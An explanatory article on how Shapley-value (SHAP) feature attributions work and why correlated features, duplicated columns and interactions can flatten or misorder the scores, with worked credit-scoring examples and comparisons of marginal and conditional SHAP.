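# Why Shapley-value attributions can spread importance across many features and obscure which variable matters most

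## What does a SHAP value say about one prediction?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Part of the demand for such explanations comes from regulators. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of adverse action notices, in which American lenders must tell applicants why they were turned down.

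SHAP usually gives nearly all inputs a nonzero score. When several inputs carry the same information, their scores can be small and similar, so a reader may be unable to tell which input mattered most, or may pick the wrong one. Rule-based explanations instead list a few conditions under which the prediction rarely changes.

A model here is a function $f$ that turns a list of inputs into a number, its prediction, such as a credit score or the probability that a customer will renew a subscription. Each input variable, such as income or age, is a feature. Two features are correlated when their values tend to move together, as age and length of credit history do. They are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other.

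Explaining one prediction is different from explaining the whole model, even when the model is very simple. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficient describes how strongly the prediction responds to that feature for everybody. But the feature's contribution to one applicant's score also depends on the applicant's own value and, as Chen and colleagues point out, on the value chosen for comparison. SHAP explains individual predictions first, then averages across them to rank features over a whole dataset.

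### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, applies to any situation where groups of players produce something together. Chen and colleagues use a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ comes to work. Now let the employees arrive one at a time, in some order $\pi$, and note how much the profit rises when employee $i$ joins the group $P_i(\pi)$ of those already there. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all $n!$ possible orders of the $n$ employees:

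$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\,\big]$$

In SHAP the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when one knows only the features in $S$.

An invented credit score starts at 300 points and adds 4 points for every $1,000 of income and 5 points for every year of credit history. The two features are independent. The average applicant earns $50,000 and has ten years of history, so the average score is 550. One applicant earns $80,000, has four years of history, and scores 640. The explanation has to account for the 90-point difference between this applicant's score and the average.

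The expected score is 550 when nothing is known about the applicant. It is 300 + 320 + 50 = 670 when only the income is known, and 300 + 200 + 20 = 520 when only the history is known. The two features can be revealed in two orders, with either income or history first.

| Order | Step for income | Step for history |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 670 − 550 = +120 | 640 − 670 = −30 |
| History, then income | 640 − 520 = +120 | 520 − 550 = −30 |
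| Average (SHAP value) | +120 | −30 |

Income raised the score by 120 points relative to the average, and the short history lowered it by 30. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show in a corollary that each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the mean. Here that gives 4 × (80 − 50) = 120 for income and 5 × (4 − 10) = −30 for history.

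The two rows of the table agree because the model adds its features up. Suppose the lender also deducts 50 points from anyone who has both an income above $70,000 and less than five years of history. One applicant in five meets each condition, and one in 25 meets both, so the expected deduction is 2 points before either feature is known. Learning that the applicant meets one condition raises it to 10, and learning that they meet both raises it to 50. The feature added first therefore accounts for 8 points of the deduction, and the second for 40. Averaging the two orders gives each feature −24, so the SHAP values become +96 for income and −54 for history.

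The calculation requires four values of $v$ for two features and more than a million for twenty, because the number of groups doubles with each added feature. Software for general models therefore samples some of the groups or orders and estimates the rest. Faster methods exist for linear models and models made of decision trees.

### Filling in the unknown features

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the value function, $v(S)$, must specify what replaces the features outside $S$. Two versions of it are the most common. In both formulas below, $x_S$ stands for the known values of the case, $X$ for a random case from the data and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$.

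Marginal SHAP (or interventional SHAP) keeps the known features fixed and averages the prediction over values of the other features drawn without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional SHAP (or observational SHAP) averages the prediction over values of the other features that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

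When a 22-year-old applicant's credit history is the unknown feature, marginal SHAP fills it in with values from the whole dataset, including histories of thirty years. Conditional SHAP uses only the short histories that 22-year-olds have. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions generally agree only when the features are independent. The credit example did not require a choice between them because its features were independent.

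Marginal and conditional SHAP both have drawbacks. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that were absent from its training data, where its output may be irrelevant to any real case. They cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so that the explanations looked fair. Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations but requires knowing how every group of features relates to the rest, which can seldom be determined from the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a dataset will have exactly that height, so there are almost no cases to average over. Conditional SHAP can also give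 a score to a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use.

Papers disagree about which version of SHAP is standard. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, then assumed independent features to make the computation manageable, which turns it into the marginal formula. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal version has since become dominant, and the most common open-source packages use it. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one. Anyone reading a SHAP chart therefore has to find out which version the software computed.

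### The four axioms

The appeal of the Shapley value lies in a uniqueness theorem. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state the four axioms that single it out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount there is to divide.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
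- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the two. (The −24 points for the deduction could simply be added to the earlier scores for this reason.)

SHAP values divide up the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction. Because of the efficiency property, they add up to exactly that difference, as +120 and −30 add up to the difference of 90.

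The axioms behind Shapley values include no preference for explanations that use few features. If forty features each nudge the prediction, all forty will normally get nonzero scores. LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around one prediction, includes a penalty for complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee set that penalty to zero to make LIME's fitting procedure yield Shapley values.

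The axioms also constrain less than they seem to, because they apply to the game $v$ and only indirectly to the model $f$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) object that different choices of $v$ give very different scores, each the unique solution to its own game, and they argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little far, because the theorem does rule out every other way of dividing the prediction once the value function $v$ is fixed, but it doesn't help in choosing $v$.

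### What the user sees

Most people first see SHAP values in a chart. A waterfall chart for one prediction starts at the average output and moves left or right by each feature's SHAP value until it reaches the model's output for that case. The SHAP software package sorts the features by the size of their values and combines the smallest if there are too many to fit within the limit, which is ten rows by default. A local bar chart shows the same values as separate bars.

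SHAP's *waterfall plot* page explains a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For this kind of model, the default chart is in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so a bar of length 1 does not correspond to a fixed change in probability.

The package also plots a ranking of features for the whole model. According to SHAP's *bar plot* page, a feature's global importance is the average of its absolute SHAP values over all the cases supplied. Using absolute values prevents a +120 for one applicant from cancelling a −120 for another. But the average hides how a feature's importance is distributed across applicants. A feature that shifts the prediction by 100 points for one applicant in fifty and by nothing for the rest has a global importance of 2. It ranks below a feature that shifts every prediction by 3, even though it may have decided the outcome for the applicants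 it affected.

People usually read the longest bar in these charts as the feature that mattered most. Sarpong and Commey describe the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, reads a plot for one person, Johnny D, this way and names age, class and gender as the most important variables for his prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise says that the size of a Shapley value reflects how much the feature influences the prediction, and that its sign gives the direction.

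### Four meanings of "matters most"

Whether that reading is right depends on what "mattered most" means, and there are at least four candidates.

SHAP directly measures which feature accounts for the largest share of a prediction's deviation from the average. That share depends on the comparison group as much as on the applicant. In the linear credit model, someone with exactly the average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the coefficient. Chen and colleagues note that the choice of reference cases also changes what the scores explain. If the reference cases for a person's predicted risk of death are all older men, the scores explain how that person differs from older men, and they mostly don't show a high risk due to age itself.

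A person refused credit is more likely to want to know which feature would have the largest effect if changed. Suppose an applicant has the average income of $50,000 and four years of history, and scores 520. SHAP attributes the whole 30-point shortfall to history, so history has the only bar on the chart. Yet an extra $10,000 of income would add 40 points, more than six further years of history would. The documentation for the waterfall chart notes this limit with an example from its income data. A capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of a high income, but the chart cannot show how a different capital gain would change the prediction. The documentation uses a scatter plot of many people to show this. In that plot, small capital gains lower the predicted chance of a high income more than no gain does.

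Developers deciding which data to collect often want to know which feature has the largest loss if removed, meaning how much accuracy the model would lose if they retrained it without that feature. The SHAP package calls two features redundant if a model could use either one and be equally accurate. Removing one of them and retraining then doesn't reduce accuracy, even if its SHAP bar is long, because the model can use the other. A Shapley-style measure in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) comes closer to this meaning. It replaces the prediction for one case with the average squared error made when only the features in $S$ are available, and divides the reduction in that error among the features. But it averages over every group the feature might join, so its result is not the loss from removing the feature while keeping all the others.

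Finally, people may mean that a feature causes the outcome in the real world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, tested this reading on customers they had simulated, so they knew every cause. They trained a model on eight features to predict who would renew a subscription. The three highest-ranked features globally were the discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported. Advertising had no effect on renewal. The model used it because advertising spending reflected how recently the product had been upgraded and how much the customer used it, both of which did affect renewal. Reported bugs went with a higher predicted chance of renewal because keen users report more bugs, though reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one made renewal less likely. The model was sound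 for forecasting revenue, but using it to guide decisions would have led the company to spend more on advertising without increasing renewals.

The name "interventional" can cause the same confusion. Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention in marginal SHAP changes the numbers fed into the model, not the incomes, bugs or advertising budgets that those numbers describe.

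## Why do correlated features share the credit?

Features that carry the same signal can share the credit for it in two ways. Conditional SHAP credits any feature that helps predict the model's output, even one the model doesn't use. Fitting may also spread the model's weights over all the overlapping features, and then marginal SHAP divides the credit too.

### Exact copies

Suppose a dataset has $d$ identical columns and the model uses only the first, so $f(x) = x_1$. Each column averages 0 and has the value 1 in the case being explained, so the SHAP values must add up to 1.

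Under conditional SHAP, the expected prediction is 0 for someone who knows none of the columns. Anyone who learns one column can work out all the others, including $x_1$, so the expected prediction jumps to 1. In every order of arrival, the column that arrives first accounts for the whole point and the rest add nothing. Each column comes first in $1/d$ of the orders, so its SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\cdot 1 + \frac{d-1}{d}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{d}$$

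With 20 copies, the only column the model uses gets 0.05, and so does each of the 19 that it doesn't use.

Under marginal SHAP, learning the seventh column's value doesn't change the expected prediction, because the values substituted for $x_1$ still come from the whole dataset and average 0. Only learning the first column's value changes it, so that column gets the full point of credit and its copies get none.

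Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against conditional SHAP using an example with two identical features. Both are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability, and the model outputs the value of the first, so the average prediction is 1/2. When both are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average, and conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4 even though the model ignores the second.

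This does not break the dummy axiom, because in the conditional game the copy provides information about $x_1$ when $x_1$ is not already known. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a stricter axiom for the model itself, which requires a feature to get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal SHAP satisfies this version, but conditional SHAP does not.

### Partly correlated features

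Most overlapping features are not exact copies. Take two normally distributed (Gaussian) features, each standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. The model again uses only the first, so $f = x_1$. For such features, the expected value of $x_1$ for someone who knows only $x_2$ is $r x_2$. The four values of the conditional game are

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=r x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1$$

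and the two orders of arrival give:

| Order | Step for feature 1 | Step for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | $x_1$ | $0$ |
| 2, then 1 | $x_1 - r x_2$ | $r x_2$ |
| Average (SHAP value) | $x_1 - r x_2/2$ | $r x_2/2$ |

At $r = 0.9$ and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, conditional SHAP gives 0.55 to the feature the model uses and 0.45 to the one it doesn't use. Marginal SHAP gives them 1 and 0, regardless of the correlation.

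The same thing happens between features that the model does use. For a model $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional SHAP value of the first feature as

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

and the second feature's value is the same with the indices swapped. If the weights are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the SHAP values are 2 and 3 when the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.9 they are 2.45 and 2.55, which on a chart looks like a tie.

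Conditional SHAP can also rank features in the wrong order. With $f = x_1$ and $r = 0.9$, a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.5$ gives 0.325 to $x_1$ and 0.675 to $x_2$, which the model does not use. The unused feature gets the larger score whenever $r x_2$ has the same sign as $x_1$ and is further from zero. For Gaussian features, this happens in a fraction $\arcsin(r)/\pi$ of cases, which is about 17% at a correlation of 0.5 and 36% at 0.9. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) likewise found regions where the Shapley value fails to select the more influential of two Gaussian features in a linear model.

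Averaging over many cases reduces this problem. In a global SHAP ranking at $r = 0.9$, the feature the model uses would have an average absolute value of about 0.50 and the unused one about 0.36. The order is right, but a reader would still conclude that the model relies heavily on a feature it doesn't use.

### When the model spreads its weights

Marginal SHAP concentrates the credit on one copy only if the model relies mainly on that copy. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the earlier formula for linear models, weight times distance from the mean, holds for marginal SHAP even when features are correlated. So the split of credit between identical columns depends entirely on the weights the fitting procedure happened to give them.

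If two columns are identical, the data cannot determine their separate weights, because weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 30 and −28 all produce the same predictions. With 30 and −28, a marginal SHAP chart would show two long bars pointing in opposite directions, even though both columns contain the same values.

Ridge regression, a common way of fitting linear models, splits weight evenly among identical columns because it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 2 on one column adds 4 units of penalty, but a weight of 1 on each of two columns adds only 2. In general, the penalty for placing a total weight $w$ on $d$ identical columns is smallest when each column gets $w/d$. Marginal SHAP then gives every copy $1/d$ of the credit, as conditional SHAP would.

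The Lasso instead penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both of these cases, so spreading the weight does not reduce the penalty. Chen, Janizek and colleagues write that the Lasso tends to pick a few features from each correlated group, while the Elastic Net, which combines the two penalties, spreads the weight. Random forests, which average many decision trees, usually spread it as well. Each split in a tree can choose only from a random subset of the features, so different splits use different copies. Boosted trees, which are built one after another, can instead concentrate the credit on one copy.

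When the model spreads its weights across correlated features, marginal SHAP describes it correctly. A ridge model with equal weights on 20 copies of a feature responds only slightly to each copy, as anyone could confirm by editing one column and rerunning the model. The small scores correctly reflect the effect of each column, but they mislead a reader who takes them to measure the importance of the quantity that all 20 columns record.

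### Five income columns

Credit sharing can change which feature comes first. Suppose a lender's database holds income in five identical columns, perhaps because several departments each imported it. A model gives each of these columns a weight of 2 and gives one further feature, independent of income, a weight of 4. All six features have a mean of 0 and a value of 1 for the present applicant:

$$f = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + 2x_4 + 2x_5 + 4x_6 = 14$$

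Marginal SHAP multiplies each weight by 1, so each of the five income columns scores 2 and the independent feature scores 4. Conditional SHAP gives the same scores. The first income column added determines the other four, so it raises the expected prediction by 10 and the remaining four add nothing. Each column comes first among the five in a fifth of the orders, so its average contribution is 10/5 = 2. The independent feature adds 4 in every order. Both methods therefore rank the independent feature first, although income accounts for 10 of the 14 points.

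| | Income in one column, weight 10 | Income in five columns, weight 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each income column | 10 | 2 |
| Other feature | 4 | 4 |
| Top of the chart | Income | Other feature |

The two models make the same prediction for every real applicant, and only the way the database stores income differs. With two income columns, income would still lead at 5 per column, but with three it would fall behind at 3.33. A global ranking has the same fault, because each income column's average absolute Shapley value is also a fifth of what a single column's would be.

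If the model instead put its whole weight of 10 on one of the five income columns, marginal SHAP would assign 10 to that column and zero to the other four, so income would rank first. Conditional SHAP would still assign 2 to each of the five.

A reader who knows that the five columns hold the same quantity can add their bars to get 10, and some methods score groups of columns for this reason. But the sum doesn't always equal the score a single column would have received. Kumar and colleagues prove that under conditional SHAP, adding a redundant copy of a feature can change the other features' scores, and that the two copies' scores need not add up to the original's.

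In the Gaussian example, with $f = x_1$, a correlation of 0.9 and both values equal to 1, the scores were 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of $x_1$, then $x_1$ and its copy get 0.35 each and $x_2$ gets 0.30. Together, $x_1$ and its copy get 0.70, up from 0.55, because $x_2$ is added before both of them in only a third of the orders, whereas it was added before $x_1$ in half of the orders when there was no copy.

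Duplicating a feature can also shrink its total attribution. In the earlier credit example, a lender deducted 50 points when an applicant had both a high income and a short history, and each feature's share was −24. If the lender stored income twice, conditional SHAP would give the two income columns a combined −18.7 and history −29.3. The five income columns kept their total of 10 only because income was independent of the other feature and the model added the two.

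Kumar and colleagues describe a consequence for fairness audits. Suppose one column records a sensitive attribute and a second, apparently harmless column matches it perfectly. Two auditors examining the same model can get different Shapley values for the sensitive attribute if only one of them counts the second column as a separate feature.

### The effect on global importance

Correlated features also share the credit when importance means how much a feature helps predict an outcome accurately. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) applies the Shapley value to the reduction in average squared error over the whole population, much like the measure described earlier.

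Their example is an outcome

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \gamma X_3 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $X_1$ has variance 1. They ask how important $X_1$ is in four cases:

| Case | Coefficients | Features | Shapley importance of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | Identical | $\beta^2/d$ |
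| 3 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | Independent | $0$ |
| 4 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | Identical | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

(The paper prints $\gamma^2 d^2$ for case 4, but its own definition gives the value in the table. The $d-1$ features with a coefficient of $\gamma$ together explain a variance of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, which the $d$ identical features share equally.)

With $\beta = 3$ and ten features, the importance of $X_1$ falls from 9 when the features are independent to 0.9 when they are identical, although the outcome depends on $X_1$ in the same way. In case 4, with $\gamma = 1$ and ten features, $X_1$ has an importance of 8.1 although its coefficient is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion, and they reject suggestions in the literature that Shapley values overcome it. Correlation also distorts leave-one-out importance, the loss of accuracy when one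 feature is missing, which is zero in both cases with identical features.

The number of copies needed to change a ranking depends on the measure. If income and the other feature in the lender's model each have variance 1, income explains a variance of 100 and the other feature explains 16. Five copies of income would each get 20, which still ranks them above the other feature. It would take seven copies to push income below the other feature, compared with three for ordinary SHAP values, because explained variance depends on the squared weights.

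### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

Researchers have argued for years about which version is right, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it a source of controversy. The choice matters most when the model relies on one of several correlated features and ignores the rest, because the two versions differ most in that case.

Janzing and colleagues make the best case for marginal SHAP. They argue that an explanation of a prediction should identify what caused the model's output, and that the causes are the numbers that go into the model. Anyone can change the experience field in the model's input without changing the age field, even though a real person can't gain ten years of work experience without getting older. Finding the effect of such a change requires leaving the other inputs distributed as they were, as marginal SHAP does.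 It doesn't require knowing how age and experience affect each other.

They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated Gaussian data and smartphone motion data. They defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, and the marginal scores came closer to that value. This is also the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so the result mainly shows that the two versions measure different things.

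Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to conditional SHAP. If a rule forbids a lender to use some feature and its model doesn't use it, conditional SHAP may still give that feature a large score, making it look as though the lender broke the rule. They fitted a Lasso model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, and conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

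A second problem arises when software estimates the conditional averages from exact matches in the data. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature identifies that patient's row. The features then behave like perfect copies of one another, and all of them get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave body mass index and sex identical scores. Smoothing, which averages over similar patients, reduces the effect, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst chooses.

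*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) made an early case for conditional SHAP over marginal SHAP, arguing that marginal SHAP can give wrong explanations when features are highly correlated. The main reason is that marginal SHAP feeds the model unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld, who nevertheless favours marginal SHAP, gives the example of a driving licence held by someone too young to drive. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third being the product of the other two. Marginal SHAP breaks that relation almost every time it replaces one of the three.

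Conditional SHAP can also reveal information that a model uses indirectly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on American health survey data from 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP gave it considerable importance because it was correlated with the features that were. Conditional SHAP could similarly expose a model that depends on a protected characteristic through its correlates, though Chen, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations directly, could find this too.

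They argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves should use marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model". Someone who wants to learn about the world from the data should use conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data". They ran one experiment for each purpose.

The first test used a model trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each applicant's features were ranked by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, and up to ten were set to the dataset average, one after another. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed because the model was linear in the log-odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value. The test does show that conditional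 values can direct an applicant to features the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect on the prediction.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value, using both marginal and conditional SHAP. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A Lasso model may choose the wrong gene from a correlated group, in which case marginal SHAP gives the right gene no credit. Conditional SHAP shares credit across the group, so the right gene still gets some, which helps a biologist decide what to test next.

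However, marginal SHAP also found more of the 40 genes when the Lasso was replaced with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. This worked about as well as conditional SHAP, but part of the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Spreading the credit helped find the genes, and it made little difference whether the model or the attribution method did so.

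Kumar and colleagues think the choice is a catch-22 and see it as a reason not to use Shapley values to measure importance at all. Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that many other methods have the same problem. The coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, for instance, can also divide credit among correlated features more or less arbitrarily.

A third group wants to use knowledge of real-world causes. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, and it explains a 13-degree day the same way in autumn, when that is cool, as in winter, when that is warm. Conditional SHAP gives the season half the credit for what it reveals about the temperature. But it would do the same for any unused feature with the same correlation, whether that feature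 caused the temperature or resulted from it. Their causal version gives the unused feature credit only if changing it would change the feature the model uses.

Rozenfeld makes a related argument against conditional SHAP. In the Gaussian example, adding feature 1 first gives the scores that would be appropriate if feature 1 caused feature 2, and adding feature 2 first gives those for the reverse. Conditional SHAP averages the two, so Rozenfeld concludes that it wrongly treats correlation as causation. This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects, but it is a weaker objection to using them only to find which features carry information about the prediction. The causal versions avoid the problem, but they require a diagram of which features influence which, and Chen, Covert and colleagues note that this is unavailable in the vast majority of applications.

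The experiments support choosing a version by its purpose, since each did well at the task that matched its definition. However, both versions gave the same misleading ranking in the case of the five income columns, so choosing between them does not solve that problem.

### Is an equal split fair?

Some researchers regard equal scores for interchangeable features as the correct answer. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, defend them with an extreme example:

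$$f = 10^6 x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_1 = 10^6 x_2$$

Consider a linear function $f$ of two features, each of which determines the other. The first feature has a coefficient a million times larger than the second's and also varies a million times more. Owen and Prieur's conditional Shapley measure, which divides up the variance of $f$, still makes the two features equally important. They find this reasonable, because anyone who knows either feature can calculate $f$ exactly. They prove that their measure gives two features equal importance whenever each determines the other. In this example, marginal SHAP would give the first feature a trillion times as much credit as the second.

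The symmetry axiom expresses the same idea. If two columns carry the same information, that information cannot justify ranking one above the other. Splitting the credit equally also avoids a problem with leave-one-out importance, which would give both columns zero, making both look useless. Verdinelli and Wasserman, who quote other statisticians defending Shapley values on this ground, accept the description but doubt that it solves the problem.

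The defence justifies giving the five copies of the income column equal scores, but not placing all five below the other feature. That ranking arises because the calculation treats each column as a separate player. The axioms take the list of players as given. In a company the players are people and there is seldom any doubt about how many there are, whereas the number of columns in a database may be an accident. Kumar and colleagues note more generally that it is not obvious whether two statistically related features should count as separate players, and that the scores depend on the answer.

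Verdinelli and Wasserman also question whether importance should depend on every subset of the features, since most subsets would make poor models. In the example with 20 copies, the 19 unused columns get credit only from orderings that add them before the column the model uses. This never happens when the model runs, because it always receives all 20 columns at once.

One proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, drops the symmetry axiom. As Kumar and colleagues describe the method, it averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If one column is calculated from another, the original gets all the credit and the derived column gets none. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores become sensitive to how much the analyst knows about the causes. The credit is also still split five ways if all five income columns are copied from the same payslip, because none of them causes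 the others.

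## Why can scores be nearly equal when features are independent?

Correlation can flatten scores, and so can the way a model combines its features, so even independent features can get equal SHAP values. All the features in the examples below are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

### Features that multiply

Kumar and colleagues examine a model that multiplies $d$ features, each with a mean of zero:

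$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$$

The expected value of a product of independent features is the product of their expected values. Since each feature here has mean zero, a single unknown feature makes the expected prediction zero, so $v(S)$ is zero for every group except the full set. Whatever order the features are added in, the last one accounts for the whole prediction. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orders, so each gets $f(x)/d$, however large or small its own value.

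Suppose a model multiplies three features with values 0.5, 2 and 10. The prediction is 10, and each feature gets a score of 3.33. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 20 to the prediction, compared with 5 for the second and 1 for the third. The equal scores are correct as a measure of what happens when a feature is replaced with its mean of zero, since replacing any one of the three would reduce the prediction to zero.

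The tie is exact only because the means are zero. If a model multiplies two features that both have a mean of 1, and their values are 2 and 5, the SHAP values are 3 and 6.

Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. Without it, a method could, for example, give nothing to features that never contribute and divide the prediction equally among the rest. Applied to a linear model, that rule would score a feature with a tiny effect the same as one with a huge effect, so nobody would use it. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP is just as uninformative about a product, at least for someone who wants to know which change to the inputs would move the prediction most. A pure product is an extreme case, though. Most models also contain effects that add up, and SHAP does distinguish features by those.

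### All conditions or any condition

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) only if an applicant meets four conditions, and half of all applicants meet each one. The average prediction is 1/16. For an applicant who meets all four, each condition revealed doubles the expected prediction, so the four steps are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Every condition takes each place in a quarter of the orders, and its SHAP value is

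$$\phi_i = \frac{0.0625 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5}{4} \approx 0.234$$

A second model approves anyone who meets at least one of two conditions, and again half of applicants meet each. The average prediction is 0.75. If an applicant meets both, whichever condition is revealed first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each condition 0.125, although either alone would have been enough for approval.

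Both charts show bars of equal length. Yet failing one condition would cost the first applicant the loan and would make no difference to the second. The length of the bars doesn't reveal which kind of model produced them, because it also depends on how common the conditions are. With suitable numbers, the two kinds of model give identical charts for an applicant who meets both conditions:

| | Either condition suffices | Model requires both conditions |
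|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who meet each condition | 20% | 60% |
| Average prediction | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Expected prediction once one condition is known to hold | 1 | 0.6 |
| SHAP value of each condition | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Prediction if the applicant failed one condition | 1 | 0 |

A rule-based explanation would normally list one condition for the first model and two for the second.

Conditions that the model requires equally can also get unequal scores. If half of applicants meet one condition and a tenth meet the other, and the model requires both, the SHAP values for an applicant who meets both are 0.275 and 0.675. The rarer condition scores higher because it separates this applicant further from the average one, but failing either condition would lead to rejection.

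Verdinelli and Wasserman question the efficiency axiom on similar grounds, since they see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. In the four-condition model, failing any one condition loses the full point, so the four losses sum to 4, while the four SHAP values sum to only 0.94.

### Interactions inside single-feature scores

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the features' separate effects don't account for. For two features it is

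$$m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

and larger groups have interactions of their own. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each interaction evenly among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

In the earlier credit example, the deduction gave income and history −24 points each, which is a separate effect of −8 plus half of an interaction of −32. In the table above, each 0.32 is a separate effect of 0.64 plus an interaction share of −0.32 when either condition suffices, and a separate effect of 0.24 plus a share of 0.08 when the model requires both. The chart shows only the totals. A feature's separate effect and its share of an interaction can cancel, so a decisive feature can score zero.

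Interaction indices report these parts separately. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes one that scores each feature and each pair, and the scores still add up to the difference from the average. For the two models in the table, the pair scores are −0.64 and +0.16. When both single scores are positive, a negative pair score means that the conditions substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they reinforce each other.

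A pair score can mislead on its own. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two models that each use two conditions, each of which holds half the time. The first model accepts applicants who meet either condition, and the applicant meets both. The second requires both conditions, and the applicant meets only the first. In both cases, the pair score is −0.25 and the first condition's SHAP value is 0.125, even though that condition is sufficient by itself in the first model and has no effect on the decision in the second, because the other condition fails.

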